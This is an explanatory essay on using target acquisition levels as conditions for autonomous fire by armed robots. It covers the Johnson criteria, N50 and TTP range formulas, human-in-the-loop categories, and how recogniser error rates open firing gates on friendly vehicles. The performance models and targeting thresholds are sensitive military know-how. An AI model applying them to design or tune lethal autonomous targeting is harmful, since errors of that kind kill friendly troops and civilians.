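# Target Acquisition Levels as Conditions for Autonomous Fire by Armed Robots

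## The four acquisition levels and what it means to make firing depend on them

An armed robot is an unmanned ground vehicle that carries a weapon. A person may drive it and fire the weapon remotely, or the robot's own software may do some or all of this. If software has a part in firing, someone must decide in advance what the robot has to establish about a target before it may shoot. Armies grade what is known about a target in four acquisition levels: detection (something is there), classification (what broad class of thing it is), recognition (what kind within the class) and identification (which model). The levels describe how much an observer can make out. Whether they are also good conditions for opening fire depends first on what each one means.

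Suppose a robot is watching a field at night, and its thermal camera shows a warm shape at the edge of a wood. The shape may be a deer, a farmer, an enemy tank with its engine running, or a friendly soldier returning from patrol. The robot's response to the same image depends on the operator's setting. If the robot is set to fire on detection, it may fire now. If it is set to fire on recognition, it has to wait until its software can distinguish, say, a tank from a personnel carrier. If it may fire only on order, it sends the image to a person and waits.

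### The definitions of 2005

*Acquisition Level Definitions and Observables for Human Targets* (Self, Miller and Dixon, 2005) defines acquisition levels for people as well as vehicles. The paper, from the Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate, a US Army laboratory at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, revises older Army definitions that suited combat vehicles and helicopters but were little help with a man carrying something down a city street. It keeps the order of difficulty, in which each level is harder to reach than the one before. It also keeps the nesting of labels as far as possible. For example, a T-72 is a tank, and a tank is a tracked vehicle.

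| Level | What the observer can tell | Example for a vehicle | Example for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Something may be of military interest and deserves a closer look | A warm shape by the trees | A warm shape by the trees |
| Classification | The broad class | Tracked, as against wheeled | Human, as against another animal |
| Recognition | The category within the class; for people, signs of special military interest | Tank, as against personnel carrier | Carrying a long object in both hands |
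| Identification | The model; for people, whether the person is armed or potentially a combatant | M1A2, as against T-80 | Carrying a rifle, as against a rake or shovel |

An observer has detected an object when he or she acts on it by stopping the search, changing the magnification or turning another sensor on the spot. Sometimes the only reason is that the object is in a likely place. Under Self and colleagues' definition, detection does not imply that the object is of military interest, and a number of false alarms typically come before it. They reject the stronger usage of some analysts, for whom detection does imply military interest. A robot set to fire on detection may therefore shoot at anything that would make a soldier take a closer look.

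At classification, the observer can put the object in a broad class. The classes include tracked vehicles, wheeled vehicles, aircraft and humans, but also "other animal" and non-military inanimate objects. The deer at the edge of the wood is classified once it is correctly labelled as an animal, and so is a sun-warmed boulder once it is labelled as an inanimate object. A level specifies only how precise the label is, so the instruction "fire on classification" is incomplete until someone specifies which classes count as targets. The same is true of the two levels above it.

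For vehicles, recognition means telling a tank from a personnel carrier, or a bulldozer from an excavator. Identification means telling a BMP-1 from a BMP-2 (two Soviet-designed infantry fighting vehicles), or a four-door saloon from a two-door coupé. How close the robot must come before its camera can support either level depends on the sensor's resolution. Self and colleagues point out that it also depends on how much the possible targets look alike and how much of the background resembles a target.

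### Three meanings of "identification"

Self and colleagues print the older definitions, from about 1992, in an appendix. The Army had built them into combat simulations such as CASTFOREM, and the laboratory into ACQUIRE, its family of models that predict how well an observer can acquire a target from a sensor image. The old and new definitions differ little for military vehicles up to the recognition level. At each of those levels, the older text adds that the observer has not determined which force the target belongs to.

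The two versions define identification differently. Under the definition from about 1992, an observer who has identified a target knows both its model and its allegiance, meaning which side it belongs to. That definition is tied to combat identification, the process of establishing allegiance well enough to decide whether to fire. The 2005 version requires only the model, and it states that none of its levels confirms which force a weapon or a person belongs to.

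The change matters to anyone who sets a condition for fire. If both sides in a war drive T-72s, a robot that has "identified" one under the older definition has also established whose tank it is. Under the newer definition, the robot can fully meet the condition and still destroy a tank from its own side. Establishing allegiance takes other evidence, such as markings, beacons or knowledge of where friendly units are.

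Infantry soldiers use the word in yet another way. The US Army's rifle training circular, *TC 3-22.9* (2016), defines identifying a target as sorting it into friend, foe or noncombatant, and makes this the second step of target acquisition, after detection. This doesn't require knowing the target's model. A sensor engineer and a rifleman could both agree to the rule "fire only at identified targets" when the engineer meant targets known to be a particular model, such as a T-72, and the rifleman meant targets known to be enemies. A written condition for autonomous fire needs to state which meaning it uses. From here on, identification means determining the model, as in 2005, not determining that the target is hostile.

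The two sets of definitions also make different assumptions about who is on the battlefield. The older list of classes has only one entry for people on foot, "dismounted infantry", so an observer can only classify a person on foot, even the farmer at the edge of the wood, as a soldier. The 2005 list replaces that entry with "humans" and adds civilian vehicles, from pick-ups to excavators.

### Why people do not fit the hierarchy

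The simple hierarchy became harder to apply when people were added to it. Self and colleagues state that telling people apart, especially combatants from non-combatants, does not fit it. With vehicles, each finer label implies the coarser ones, so an observer who labels a vehicle a T-72 also knows it is a tank and a tracked vehicle. Labels for people do not nest in this way. Someone with a rifle may be an infantryman, a policeman or a guard, and a hard hat may be a soldier's or a builder's. Clothing, posture and what a person is holding are separate observations, and none of them implies the others.

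An observer therefore has to weigh them together, along with whatever he or she knows about the situation, to judge whether someone is a combatant. For Self and colleagues, the decision to shoot comes after that judgement and depends on the rules of engagement, the orders that state when troops may use force.

The upper two levels change meaning as a result. A person reaches recognition when equipment, posture or a carried object (or the lack of any) marks him or her as of special military interest. A long object held in both hands is enough, even if it is a rake rather than a rifle. A person reaches identification when the observer can tell whether he or she is armed or potentially a combatant. So a robot with a single "identification" setting would test which machine a vehicle is, but would make something close to a judgement of threat about a person.

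The 2005 scheme adds a further level, feature identification, for the things people wear and carry. At this level an observer can name an object or its origin, for example by telling an AK-47 from an M16, one make of anti-tank launcher from another, or a French infantry uniform from a Chinese one. The level also covers recognizing the make and model of a civilian car and picking out a particular face in a crowd. The boundary with identification is not sharp, because telling a handgun from a mobile phone is listed under identification, while telling a revolver from a mobile phone is listed under feature identification. A national uniform comes closer to showing allegiance than anything else in the scheme, but the statement that no level confirms allegiance still applies.

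These entries were based on fewer measurements than those for tanks. Self and colleagues acknowledged that researchers had run only a few of the many field trials needed for such "non-traditional" targets. Work was still under way on posture, movement, sequences of activity and group behaviour as signs of a combatant, and they hoped to finish most of the research by the end of 2006.

### The firing gate

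A firing gate is a rule that a robot may fire only once it has reached a stated acquisition level or received an order. Self and colleagues name two uses for the laboratory's levels, war-game simulations and the specification and testing of sensors. The laboratory did not write them for firing gates. *Target Acquisition Performance Modeling of Infrared Imaging Systems* (Ratches, Vollmerhausen and Driggers, 2001), a review of forty years of the laboratory's modelling, describes a model of a human observer and an infrared camera taken together. Designers use it to judge how well a group of observers would detect, recognise and identify targets with a given camera. An engineer who writes that a camera allows recognition at a certain range is therefore describing how well people can recognise targets in its images at that range.

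According to Self and colleagues, the classical levels were meant to give an observer growing awareness of a target and to relate that awareness to the rules of engagement. But the observer still judged how the rules applied to what they saw. A gate replaces the observer's perception with a software label and their judgement with a fixed rule.

To see where the gate sits, it helps to follow one engagement from start to finish.

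1. **Search.** The robot sweeps its sensors across a sector.
2. **Acquire.** Software picks out an object and labels it. The four levels belong to this step, and the label may grow finer as the robot zooms in or drives closer.
3. **Track.** The software keeps hold of the object while it, or the robot, moves.
4. **Decide.** The robot checks the target against the gate. If several targets pass, it also needs an order of priority. *TC 3-22.9* has soldiers take the most dangerous threat first and, among equal threats, near before far and stationary before moving.
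5. **Aim.** The robot turns the weapon, allows for range and movement, and picks a point on the target.
6. **Fire.**

The condition for firing belongs to the fourth step. Software can take over tracking, ranking targets and choosing an aim point, but these tasks fall outside the four levels, and a robot can do each of them well even if it has mislabelled the target.

Designers have some freedom to choose whether the robot aims before or after the gate opens. A robot that aims at the target while it waits will fire sooner once the gate opens, but until then it will be pointing a loaded weapon at something it has no permission to shoot, perhaps the returning patrol. Soldiers learn never to point a weapon at anything they do not intend to destroy. If the robot tests the target only once, when it decides to fire, and the tracker then slips from a tank to the ambulance beside it, the permission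 carries over to the ambulance. A safer design repeats the test immediately before the shot.

Even a perfect check on the acquisition level covers only the object in the sights, not a farmhouse behind the target tank. The fourth safety rule in *TC 3-22.9* also makes soldiers responsible for what is in front of and behind the target.

People and software can share these steps in many ways. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Advancements Made to the Wingman Software-in-the-Loop (SIL) Simulation* describes a US Army project that paired one crewed Humvee with one armed robotic Humvee for gunnery trials. The gunner in the crewed vehicle also detected targets for the robot and pointed the laser at them. A second gunner monitored the robot's own target acquisition and firing and helped with both. In such an arrangement, the label that permits firing may come from a person in another vehicle, the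 robot's software, or both together, so the rule has to specify whose label counts.

The Army's wider doctrine starts from a stricter condition than any of the four levels. Soldier Systems' *US Army Releases TC 3-20.31-040 Direct Fire Kill Chain* summarises a circular that treats an engagement as a continuing series of linked tasks directed at a "confirmed threat". A robot that has recognised a tank has not yet confirmed that the tank is a threat.

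### Hold fire, fire on order and fire at will

An operator can set the firing condition in three ways. Under hold fire, the robot may search for and track targets but does not shoot. Under fire on order, it may find and track targets but fires only when a person authorises it. Under fire at will, its software can trigger firing without an order once a target has reached the stated level and carries one of the permitted labels. An operator can also combine conditions, for instance by requiring both recognition and an order.

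Soldiers work under a similar scheme, which *TC 3-22.9* calls weapons control status. Under "weapons hold" they engage only if someone engages them or orders them to fire. Under "weapons tight" they engage only targets they have positively identified as enemy. Under "weapons free" they may engage anything they have not positively identified as friendly.

Weapons hold is easily confused with hold fire, but weapons hold permits fire on order and in reply to an attack, while a robot on hold fire does not shoot at all. The other two statuses depend entirely on the target's allegiance. If nobody can tell which side a target is on, a soldier may fire at it under weapons free but not under weapons tight. A robot set to fire at will on recognising a tank applies neither rule. In one respect it is more permissive than a soldier under weapons free, because the soldier must stop on seeing that the tank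 is friendly, and a robot that tests only for tanks will not.

### A person in, on or out of the loop

Policy documents describe the same choices by the human operator's role. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains the categories in Directive 3000.09, the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons. A weapon with a person "in the loop" engages only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A weapon with a person "on the loop" selects and engages targets itself, while an operator watches and can halt it. A weapon with the person "out of the loop" selects and engages targets without further human intervention.

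Fire on order keeps a person in the loop, though an order that covers a whole group of vehicles leaves more to the software than an order for a single tank. Fire at will may put the person on the loop or out of it, depending on whether anybody is watching and has time to stop the shot. The robot's setting does not show which. If the weapon fires half a second after the gate opens, an operator with a stop button can do little about the first round. Human Rights Watch (2013) counted as fully autonomous both weapons with no human in the loop and weapons whose human supervision is so limited that the supervisor is in effect out of the loop.

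Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, sees the lack of an agreed definition of "autonomous weapon" as a critical gap. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) finds no accepted benchmark for deciding whether a machine is fully autonomous, and notes that the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum across functions such as sensing, identifying and engaging. A robot that searches and tracks by itself but fires on order is more autonomous in the first two functions than in the third. A description of it therefore has to state the acquisition level required for firing, the permitted labels, and who can authorise or stop the shot.

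The Congressional Research Service observes that the American categories rest mainly on the operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, and much less on the machine's sophistication. But the directive defines an autonomous weapon by what it "can" do once activated. Read literally, that definition covers a robot with a fire-at-will setting even while its operator keeps it in the fire-on-order setting.

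## How sensor resolution and range determine which level can be reached

A robot allowed to fire at will once it recognises a tank needs an image good enough to tell a tank from a personnel carrier. The image quality depends on the target's size, its distance and how fine a detail the camera can resolve. Engineers combine these three factors into one number, the cycles on target. A cycle is one light line and one dark line, and the number of cycles on target is how many such pairs the camera could resolve if someone painted them across the target.

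Engineers state a camera's resolution in cycles per milliradian. A cycle is one light line and one dark line, and a milliradian is the angle that an object one metre across fills at a distance of one kilometre. Ratches and colleagues multiply this resolution by the angle that the target fills to get the cycles on target. If the target moves twice as far away, it fills half the angle, which halves the cycles on target. A digital camera needs at least two pixels for each cycle, one per line.

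### Johnson's experiments

John Johnson, a scientist at the Army's research laboratories at Fort Belvoir, devised this measure in 1957 and 1958. He was studying image intensifiers, which amplify faint light so that soldiers can see at night, and the Army needed a way to compare them. Testing every device on every vehicle from every side would have been slow and cumbersome, so Johnson wanted to know whether a simple pattern of bars could stand in for the vehicles.

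Donohue (1991), in *Introductory Review of Target Discrimination Criteria*, describes the procedure. Trained observers looked through an intensifier at scale models of military targets. Johnson moved a target to the distance at which the observers could only just detect it. He then placed a bar pattern at the same distance, with the same contrast as the target, and made the bars finer until the observers could barely resolve them. His result was the number of line pairs that fitted across the target's smallest dimension, usually the height of a vehicle or the width of a man. He repeated the procedure for orientation (roughly which way the target lies), recognition and identification. These are the results for four of his nine targets, seen from the side, with the average for all nine:

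| Target | Detection | Orientation | Recognition | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-48 tank | 0.75 | 1.2 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| Truck | 0.9 | 1.25 | 4.5 | 8.0 |
| Half-track | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Standing soldier | 1.5 | 1.8 | 3.8 | 8.0 |
| Average of nine targets | 1.0 | 1.4 | 4.0 | 6.4 |

At each level the numbers were similar enough for Johnson to treat their average as a constant, with errors of up to about 25%. An engineer could now test a device on a bar chart and predict how far away people using it would recognise a tank. Engineers later called these averages the Johnson criteria, and most later models of target acquisition build on them.

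Johnson's published evidence was thin. Donohue points out that Johnson did not define the levels, publish the individual readings, describe the backgrounds or give the observers' experience. The last omission matters because, in other experiments Donohue reviews, some observers consistently found targets two to three times as fast as others.

### The N50 values

In 1974 Johnson and Walter Lawson restated the criteria as probabilities. The figure for each level became the number of cycles at which observers succeed half the time, written N50. They lowered the figure for recognition from 4 cycles to 3 and added a figure of 2.5 for classification. According to Donohue, they stressed that these were representative averages and not rigid values for a specific target.

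The Army's ACQUIRE model of 1990 revised the criteria again. *History and Evolution of the Johnson Criteria* (Sjaardema, Smith and Birch, 2015) gives its standard N50 values as 0.75 cycles for detection, 1.5 for classification, 3 for recognition and 6 for identification. According to Ratches and colleagues, ACQUIRE also measures a target by the square root of its visible area instead of its height, and it combines the camera's horizontal and vertical resolution. The Army's modellers adjusted the N50 values partly so that the new measure would still match the results of older trials. An analyst who combines Johnson's original figures with the newer measure of size will therefore get the wrong ranges.

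The value for classification is the least certain of the four. It was 2.5 cycles in 1974 and 1.5 in ACQUIRE. In *The Targeting Task Performance (TTP) Metric*, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs (2004) put the historical figure for telling wheeled from tracked vehicles at 1 to 2 cycles and add that nobody can say how earlier researchers arrived at it. With only two classes to choose from, an observer who sees nothing and guesses will still be right half the time.

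### From cycles to probability

N50 gives the amount of detail needed for success half the time. To predict success at other distances, analysts use this formula:

P = (N/N50)^E / (1 + (N/N50)^E), with E = 2.7 + 0.7 × (N/N50)

P is the probability that an observer succeeds at the chosen level, given unlimited time to look. N is the number of cycles on target at the current distance, and N50 is the value for the chosen level. E, an exponent that researchers fitted to test data, sets how steeply P rises as the target comes closer. When N equals N50, their ratio is 1, so P is one half whatever the value of E.

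P is lower when the observer has little time to look. Sjaardema and colleagues account for this by multiplying P by 1 − e^(−t/τ), where t is the time spent looking and τ is the average time needed to find the target. When t equals τ, the probability is about 63% of the value from the main formula.

Suppose the target is 3 m across, about the average for the tracked vehicles in Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's tests, and the camera resolves 5 cycles per milliradian. At 1 km the target spans 3 milliradians, which gives 15 cycles on target. At other distances, the number of cycles is 15 divided by the distance in kilometres. Dividing 15 by each N50 value gives the distance at which observers succeed half the time: 20 km for detection, 10 km for classification, 5 km for recognition and 2.5 km for identification.

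At 3 km there are 5 cycles on target. For recognition, the ratio N/N50 is 5/3, or 1.67, and the exponent is 3.87. Raising 1.67 to that power gives about 7.2, so P is 7.2/8.2, or 88%. For identification the ratio is only 5/6 and the exponent 3.28, which gives 0.55/1.55, or 35%. The same calculation at other distances gives:

| Distance | Cycles on target | Detection | Classification | Recognition | Identification |
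|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 km | 10 | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 88% |
| 2.5 km | 6 | over 99% | over 99% | 94% | 50% |
| 3 km | 5 | over 99% | over 99% | 88% | 35% |
| 5 km | 3 | over 99% | 94% | 50% | 11% |
| 10 km | 1.5 | 94% | 50% | 11% | 2% |
| 20 km | 0.75 | 50% | 11% | 2% | under 1% |

So a robot at 5 km would nearly always have enough detail to detect the vehicle, but would have enough to identify it only about one time in nine.

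The ranges are much shorter for people. If a soldier is half a metre wide, the same camera resolves 2.5 cycles across him at 1 km. With Johnson's figures for a standing soldier as N50 values, the 50% ranges are about 1.7 km for detection, 660 m for recognition and 310 m for identification. None of Johnson's nine targets was a civilian, so even these ranges do not cover telling whether a person is carrying a rifle or a rake.

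### Haze, contrast and clutter

The example assumes that the camera resolves 5 cycles per milliradian at every distance. In the field, the air between the camera and the target reduces contrast, which lowers the camera's resolution.

For thermal cameras, the Army's laboratory measured the effect with a pattern of four bars slightly warmer than their background. Testers reduced the temperature difference until observers could no longer make out the bars, then increased it until they could. Finer bars need a larger difference. For one such camera, Das and Singh (2019) report in *Performance Modelling of Electro-optical Devices for Military Target Acquisition* that observers needed a difference of about 0.05 °C to resolve 1 cycle per milliradian, but more than 5 °C to resolve 5. The tank in their calculations is only 1.25 °C warmer than its surroundings, so an observer using that camera would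 resolve fewer than 4 cycles per milliradian on it even with no air in the way, and fewer with each kilometre of haze. Das and Singh calculate that an observer with an average thermal camera can recognise a tank at about 3,500 m in clear weather and about 2,000 m in poor weather.

Clutter, meaning other objects or patches in the scene that resemble a target, also shortens ranges. Donohue describes experiments by David Schmieder and colleagues, who measured how much brightness varied within patches of the scene about twice the target's height and compared this variation with the target's signal. For a 50% chance of detection, observers needed 0.5 cycles on target in low clutter, 1 in moderate and 2.5 in high. For the 3 m vehicle in the example, those values would give detection ranges of 30, 15 and 6 km. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs report that clutter can change acquisition range by a factor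 of four, and that very few features of a sensor's design matter as much. They show two thermal images of the same target, in the same place and with the same contrast. The target stands out in one image but is hard to find in the other because the objects around it have warmed up.

The N50 for detection is low partly because of how researchers score it. In Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's search experiments, observers scanned a wide field of view and zoomed in on anything interesting. Even with a good camera and plenty of targets, they typically changed the field of view three times before finding one. When an observer confirmed a target in the narrow view, the researchers counted it as detected in the wide view. Scored this way, detection requires very few cycles but comes with many false alarms.

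### Why the Army replaced the Johnson criteria

Johnson's criteria describe a camera by a single number, the finest pattern that an observer can resolve through it at the target's contrast. If two cameras have the same limit, the criteria predict the same range for both, even if one shows a tank's wheels and turret clearly and the other shows them in washed-out greys. Vollmerhausen, Jacobs and Driggers (2004), in *New metric for predicting target acquisition performance*, called the criteria "fundamentally flawed" for this reason.

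The flaw mattered less when cameras were alike, and Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found Johnson's method most accurate for comparing similar sensors under similar conditions. The method generally predicts ranges that are too short for digital cameras, which sample the scene with a grid of detectors, because the finest pattern they can show depends more on the spacing of the detectors than on the quality of the image. With noisy images, it tends to predict ranges that are too long. If software sharpens the edges in an image, the method cannot predict any benefit, because the finest visible pattern may stay the same.

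In 2004 the Army's laboratory replaced the criteria with the Targeting Task Performance metric, or TTP. It takes account of how clearly an observer can see patterns of every size, from the coarsest to the finest visible one:

TTP = ∫ √(C / CTF(ξ)) dξ

Here ξ is spatial frequency, the fineness of a pattern in cycles per milliradian. C is the target's contrast when its light or heat reaches the camera. CTF(ξ) is the lowest contrast at which an observer can see a pattern of that fineness through the camera and its display. The integral adds up the contributions from all frequencies at which the target's contrast is above this threshold. In Johnson's method, each of these frequencies would count as 1. The TTP metric weights each one by the square root of C/CTF(ξ), so additional contrast helps less and less. A frequency counts as 2 if the target has four times the threshold contrast, and as 3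 if it has nine times.

To predict success, an analyst multiplies the TTP value by the target's size and divides by the distance to it. The result is the new N, which goes into a formula of the same form as the old one. V50, the number of TTP cycles needed for success half the time, replaces N50, and the exponent becomes 1.51 + 0.24 × (N/V50).

To test the metric, Vollmerhausen and Jacobs trained soldiers to identify twelve tracked military vehicles, including the T-72, the M60 and the BMP. Each soldier first had to name at least 95% of the vehicles correctly in clear images. The researchers then blurred the images, added noise or reduced the contrast, and asked an average of 15 soldiers per experiment to name the vehicles again. The new metric predicted their success well across these conditions, while the Johnson criteria did not.

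### Lucky guesses and persistent mistakes

V50 also excludes lucky guesses, which the data behind the old N50 values included. Observers who guess between a tank, a truck and a personnel carrier will be right a third of the time. If observers score 50% and guess whenever they do not recognise the vehicle, they recognised it in only a quarter of cases. They guessed in the other three quarters and were right in a third of those, which accounts for the remaining 25%.

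Vollmerhausen and Jacobs calculate that correcting for lucky guesses raises the N50 for this kind of recognition from 3 cycles to about 5.4. For identification, it rises from 6 to about 7.4 if the original tests offered six choices, a number they had to assume because details of the tests are lacking. For the 3 m target, these corrections shorten the 50% range from 5 km to 2.8 km for recognition and from 2.5 km to 2 km for identification. On these estimates, much of recognition's apparent advantage in range arises because observers had fewer answers to guess among.

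The old values must also be converted to the new metric. Hixson, Jacobs and Vollmerhausen (2004), in *Target detection cycle criteria when using the Targeting Task Performance Metric*, found that one Johnson cycle corresponds to about 2.7 TTP cycles for recognition and identification. The corrected figures therefore become V50 values of about 14.5 and 20. An analyst who used the old value of 6 as V50 in the new formula would greatly overestimate the identification range.

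Success also rises more slowly under the new formula as the target comes closer. At half the range at which success is 50%, the old formula predicts 94% success. The new one predicts 80%, assuming the TTP value stays the same and ignoring lucky guesses.

Vollmerhausen and Jacobs found that observers answered wrongly about 10% of the time even at close range, and they could not link these errors to image quality, training or apparent motivation. A few people scored 100% on clear images, but averages over twenty observers levelled off at 90%. The laboratory's models have traditionally omitted these errors. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs offer a correction to account for them, but they do not know whether soldiers make mistakes at the same rate in the field.

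### What has changed since 2004

Most of the later work supplies better values for particular targets. *Guidance on methods and parameters for Army target acquisition models* (2007) describes experiments that produced new V50 values for recognising and identifying several sets of targets. Sjaardema and colleagues report others for small boats, where V50 was 14.0 in visible light but 10.6 in the mid-wave infrared, one of the bands that thermal cameras use. They also describe efforts to set criteria for towns, where fighters may show themselves only briefly, and for distinguishing someone pointing a rifle from someone using an axe.

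Detection has its own newer formula. The version of 2005 that Sjaardema and colleagues give makes N50 depend on the scene:

N50 = 0.75 × C × ((C/ΔT)² + 1)

In this formula, C is a score for clutter, from 1 for low to 2.7 for high, and ΔT measures how much the target's temperature differs from the background's. For a ΔT of 3 °C, N50 is about 0.8 cycles in low clutter and 3.7 in high clutter. The example vehicle's 50% detection range would then be 18 km in low clutter but only 4 km in high clutter, which is less than the 5 km recognition range calculated from the standard values.

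*A target detection model predicting field observer performance in maritime scenes* (Culpepper and Wheaton, 2014) also extends the TTP metric beyond thermal cameras and display screens. It adapts the metric to predict how well observers in the field would detect targets at sea, and compares the predictions with sightings of a small boat.

No standard V50 applies to every use, so analysts have to find the value by experiment or estimate it from similar targets. Sjaardema and colleagues conclude that none of the models adequately accounts for differences between individual observers.

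### What a 50% range means for a firing gate

The 50% range for identification is the distance at which observers correctly identify half of the vehicles they see, averaged over many observers and many vehicles. If three people each look at the same three vehicles and correctly identify three, two and one of them respectively, the probability of identification, as Vollmerhausen and Jacobs define it, is six out of nine, or 67%. The chance of identifying a particular vehicle may be higher or lower than this average.

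The average also depends on which vehicles are in the test. Vollmerhausen and Jacobs say that nobody can answer "at what range can I identify a T-72?" without knowing which other vehicles it might be. Their example is the 1991 Gulf War, in which Iraq used T-72s and Egypt, an American ally, owned both Soviet-built T-62s and American-built M60s. An observer can tell a T-72 from an M60 at a much longer range than from a T-62, because the T-72 and T-62 look similar. If allied crews had been in T-62s, a range that assumed M60s would have been too long, and a mistake could have killed those crews. A range for a firing gate therefore has to come from tests that include the friendly and civilian vehicles most easily mistaken for the target.

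Even with the right vehicles in the test, a robot should not treat the 50% range as a safe firing range, because half the attempts at identification fail at that distance. To reach 90% in the example, the robot would have to close from 2.5 km to about 1.4 km by the old formula, or to about 900 m by the new one, assuming the same 50% range and a constant TTP value. The 900 m figure does not account for the mistakes that persist at close range.

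The formulas also don't show whether an observer who fails was unable to tell what the vehicle was or named the wrong one. Ratches and colleagues report that, in the field exercises behind their original curves, observers were ordered to answer only when they were very confident, which kept false alarms extremely low. In Vollmerhausen and Jacobs's laboratory tests, observers had to pick one of the vehicles they had learned, so whenever they failed, they had named the wrong vehicle.

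At 3 km in the example, identification fails 65 times in 100. If the observer says "can't tell" each time, the firing gate stays closed and the robot loses 65 chances to fire. If the observer guesses instead, 65 vehicles are misidentified, and the gate opens for each one whose wrong name is on the list of permitted targets. Because the success rate is 35% in both cases, whoever sets the gate needs the rates of both correct and wrong identifications at each range. These rates have to come from tests of the robot's own software, because the formulas predict what people can see.

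## When software assigns the level: errors, confidence scores and tests

A target recogniser is software that finds and labels targets in sensor data. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a classical three-stage design that Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, proposed in 1993. The first stage quickly scans the whole image and picks out patches that may contain a target. The second examines those patches more closely and discards false alarms such as rocks and trees. The third labels what remains. Many newer recognisers do all of this with a single neural network, a program with millions of internal values that developers set by training it on images people have already labelled.

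For each object it finds, a recogniser outputs a box around the object, a label such as "tank" or "T-72", and a score between 0 and 1. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains a common design in which the last step of the network scores every label on its list, and the scores add up to 1. The network therefore splits the full 1 among those labels even when the vehicle in the image is not on the list. The robot takes the label with the highest score and usually ignores the object if that score is below a set threshold.

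### Why measurements on people do not carry over

The N50 values and range formulas describe people looking at a display, but software often works on different data from what the display shows. *Definitions and Performance Measures*, a textbook chapter on target recognisers, gives an example in which the software receives 120 frames a second with 16,384 brightness levels, while the person watches 30 frames a second with 256 levels.

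The software's accuracy also depends heavily on its training images. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) trained a network on the US Army night-vision laboratory's thermal video of four vehicles, among them a T-72 and a pickup, at distances from 1 to 2.5 km. The network's mean average precision (mAP), which is high when a recogniser finds most of the vehicles and gives few wrong labels, was 99.6% on other frames from the same distances but 37.7% at 3 km. At 3 km, about 30% of the boxes labelled "T-72" and about 72% of those labelled "pickup" were wrong. When trained and tested at 5 km, however, the network scored 99.5% at night and 88.3% by day.

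The range formulas do not predict this pattern. In the earlier example, a person's chance of recognising a 3 m vehicle falls only slightly between 2.5 and 3 km and is much lower at 5 km. The network's performance depended more on whether its training images covered a distance than on the distance itself.

Software does not have to follow the order of the acquisition levels either. In *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Ramirez, Overman and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes text about radar images. It outputs "T-72" without first establishing that the object is tracked or that it is a tank, and it reached 98% accuracy. *Definitions and Performance Measures* describes recognisers that compare an image only with stored examples of particular vehicle models, and derive the label "tank" from the label "T-72". Other recognisers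 use a separate network for each level, so for the same image one network may output "wheeled" while another outputs "T-72", a tracked vehicle.

A firing gate that specifies only a level is a problem if the network's list of labels contains only model names. The network then attaches a model name to every object it boxes, including a distant lorry or a boulder, and each of those objects satisfies the condition "fire on identification".

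### The level of a label and the confidence in it

Suppose the network gives one object a score of 0.60 for T-72, 0.31 for T-62, 0.08 for BMP-1 and 0.01 for truck. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the robot can add them to get a 91% probability that the object is a tank and a 99% probability that it is a tracked vehicle. The label "tracked vehicle" covers many vehicles, including friendly ones, so "T-72" is far more informative, but it will be wrong two times in five.

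A gate therefore has to specify a minimum score as well as a level. A gate set to "tracked vehicle, at least 95%" would open for this object, and one set to "T-72, at least 95%" would not. The scores of the other labels also matter. If friendly forces drive T-62s, a 31% chance that the tank is a T-62 is a strong reason not to fire, but a gate that uses only the top label ignores it. To prevent this, whoever sets the gate can also set a maximum for the combined score of all models that friendly forces use.

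Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025), in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*, measured how much accuracy depends on the level. They trained networks on simulated radar images of ten vehicle types and tested them on real ones. The networks labelled 87.9% of the images correctly but labelled 20.4% of the T-72s as T-62s. When Camus and colleagues treated both as "main battle tank", accuracy rose to 92.1%, only because confusing the two tanks no longer counted as an error. If one side drives T-72s and the other T-62s, those errors matter most.

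### Detection rate, false alarm rate and the confusion matrix

The detection rate is the share of real targets that the recogniser reports. A recogniser could reach 100% by reporting a target at every pixel, so the figure means little without the false alarm rate, which is how often the recogniser reports a target where there is none. Raising the score threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the recogniser miss more real targets.

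Engineers count false alarms per image, per hour or per square kilometre, and the result depends on their counting rules. *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that one rock in a video can produce 30 false alarms a second, or just one in total if testers count each object once. The chapter estimates that to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square kilometre, testers would have to check an area nearly the size of Connecticut for real targets.

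Testers use a confusion matrix to see which vehicles the recogniser mixes up, since neither rate shows this. The matrix is a table that counts the labels given to each true type. This one uses invented figures for a war like the one in the earlier Gulf example, in which the enemy has T-72s and BMP-1s and friendly forces have T-62s and M60s. The recogniser is tested on each type 100 times. "No label" means the top score was below the threshold.

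| True vehicle | Labelled T-72 | Labelled BMP-1 | Labelled T-62 | Labelled M60 | No label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 (enemy) | 74 | 2 | 18 | 1 | 5 |
| BMP-1 (enemy) | 2 | 90 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| T-62 (friendly) | 14 | 1 | 78 | 3 | 4 |
| M60 (friendly) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 91 | 4 |

The recogniser labels 333 of the 400 vehicles correctly, an accuracy of 83%. That figure counts all errors equally, but their consequences differ greatly if the gate permits fire at T-72s and BMP-1s. Labelling a T-72 as a BMP-1 changes nothing, because both are permitted targets. Labelling a T-72 as a T-62 prevents fire at an enemy tank, and labelling a T-62 as a T-72 permits fire at a friendly one. The gate permits fire at 168 of the 200 enemy vehicles and at 17 of the 200 friendly ones, including 15 T-62s. If it required only the label "tank", it would permit fire at 95 of the 100 T-62s and 95 of the 100 M60s.

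The danger also depends on how common each vehicle is. Suppose that only T-62s and T-72s pass the robot, with ten friendly T-62s for every enemy T-72. Among 100 T-72s and 1,000 T-62s, the gate would open for 76 enemy tanks and 150 friendly ones, so about two-thirds of its openings would be for friendly tanks.

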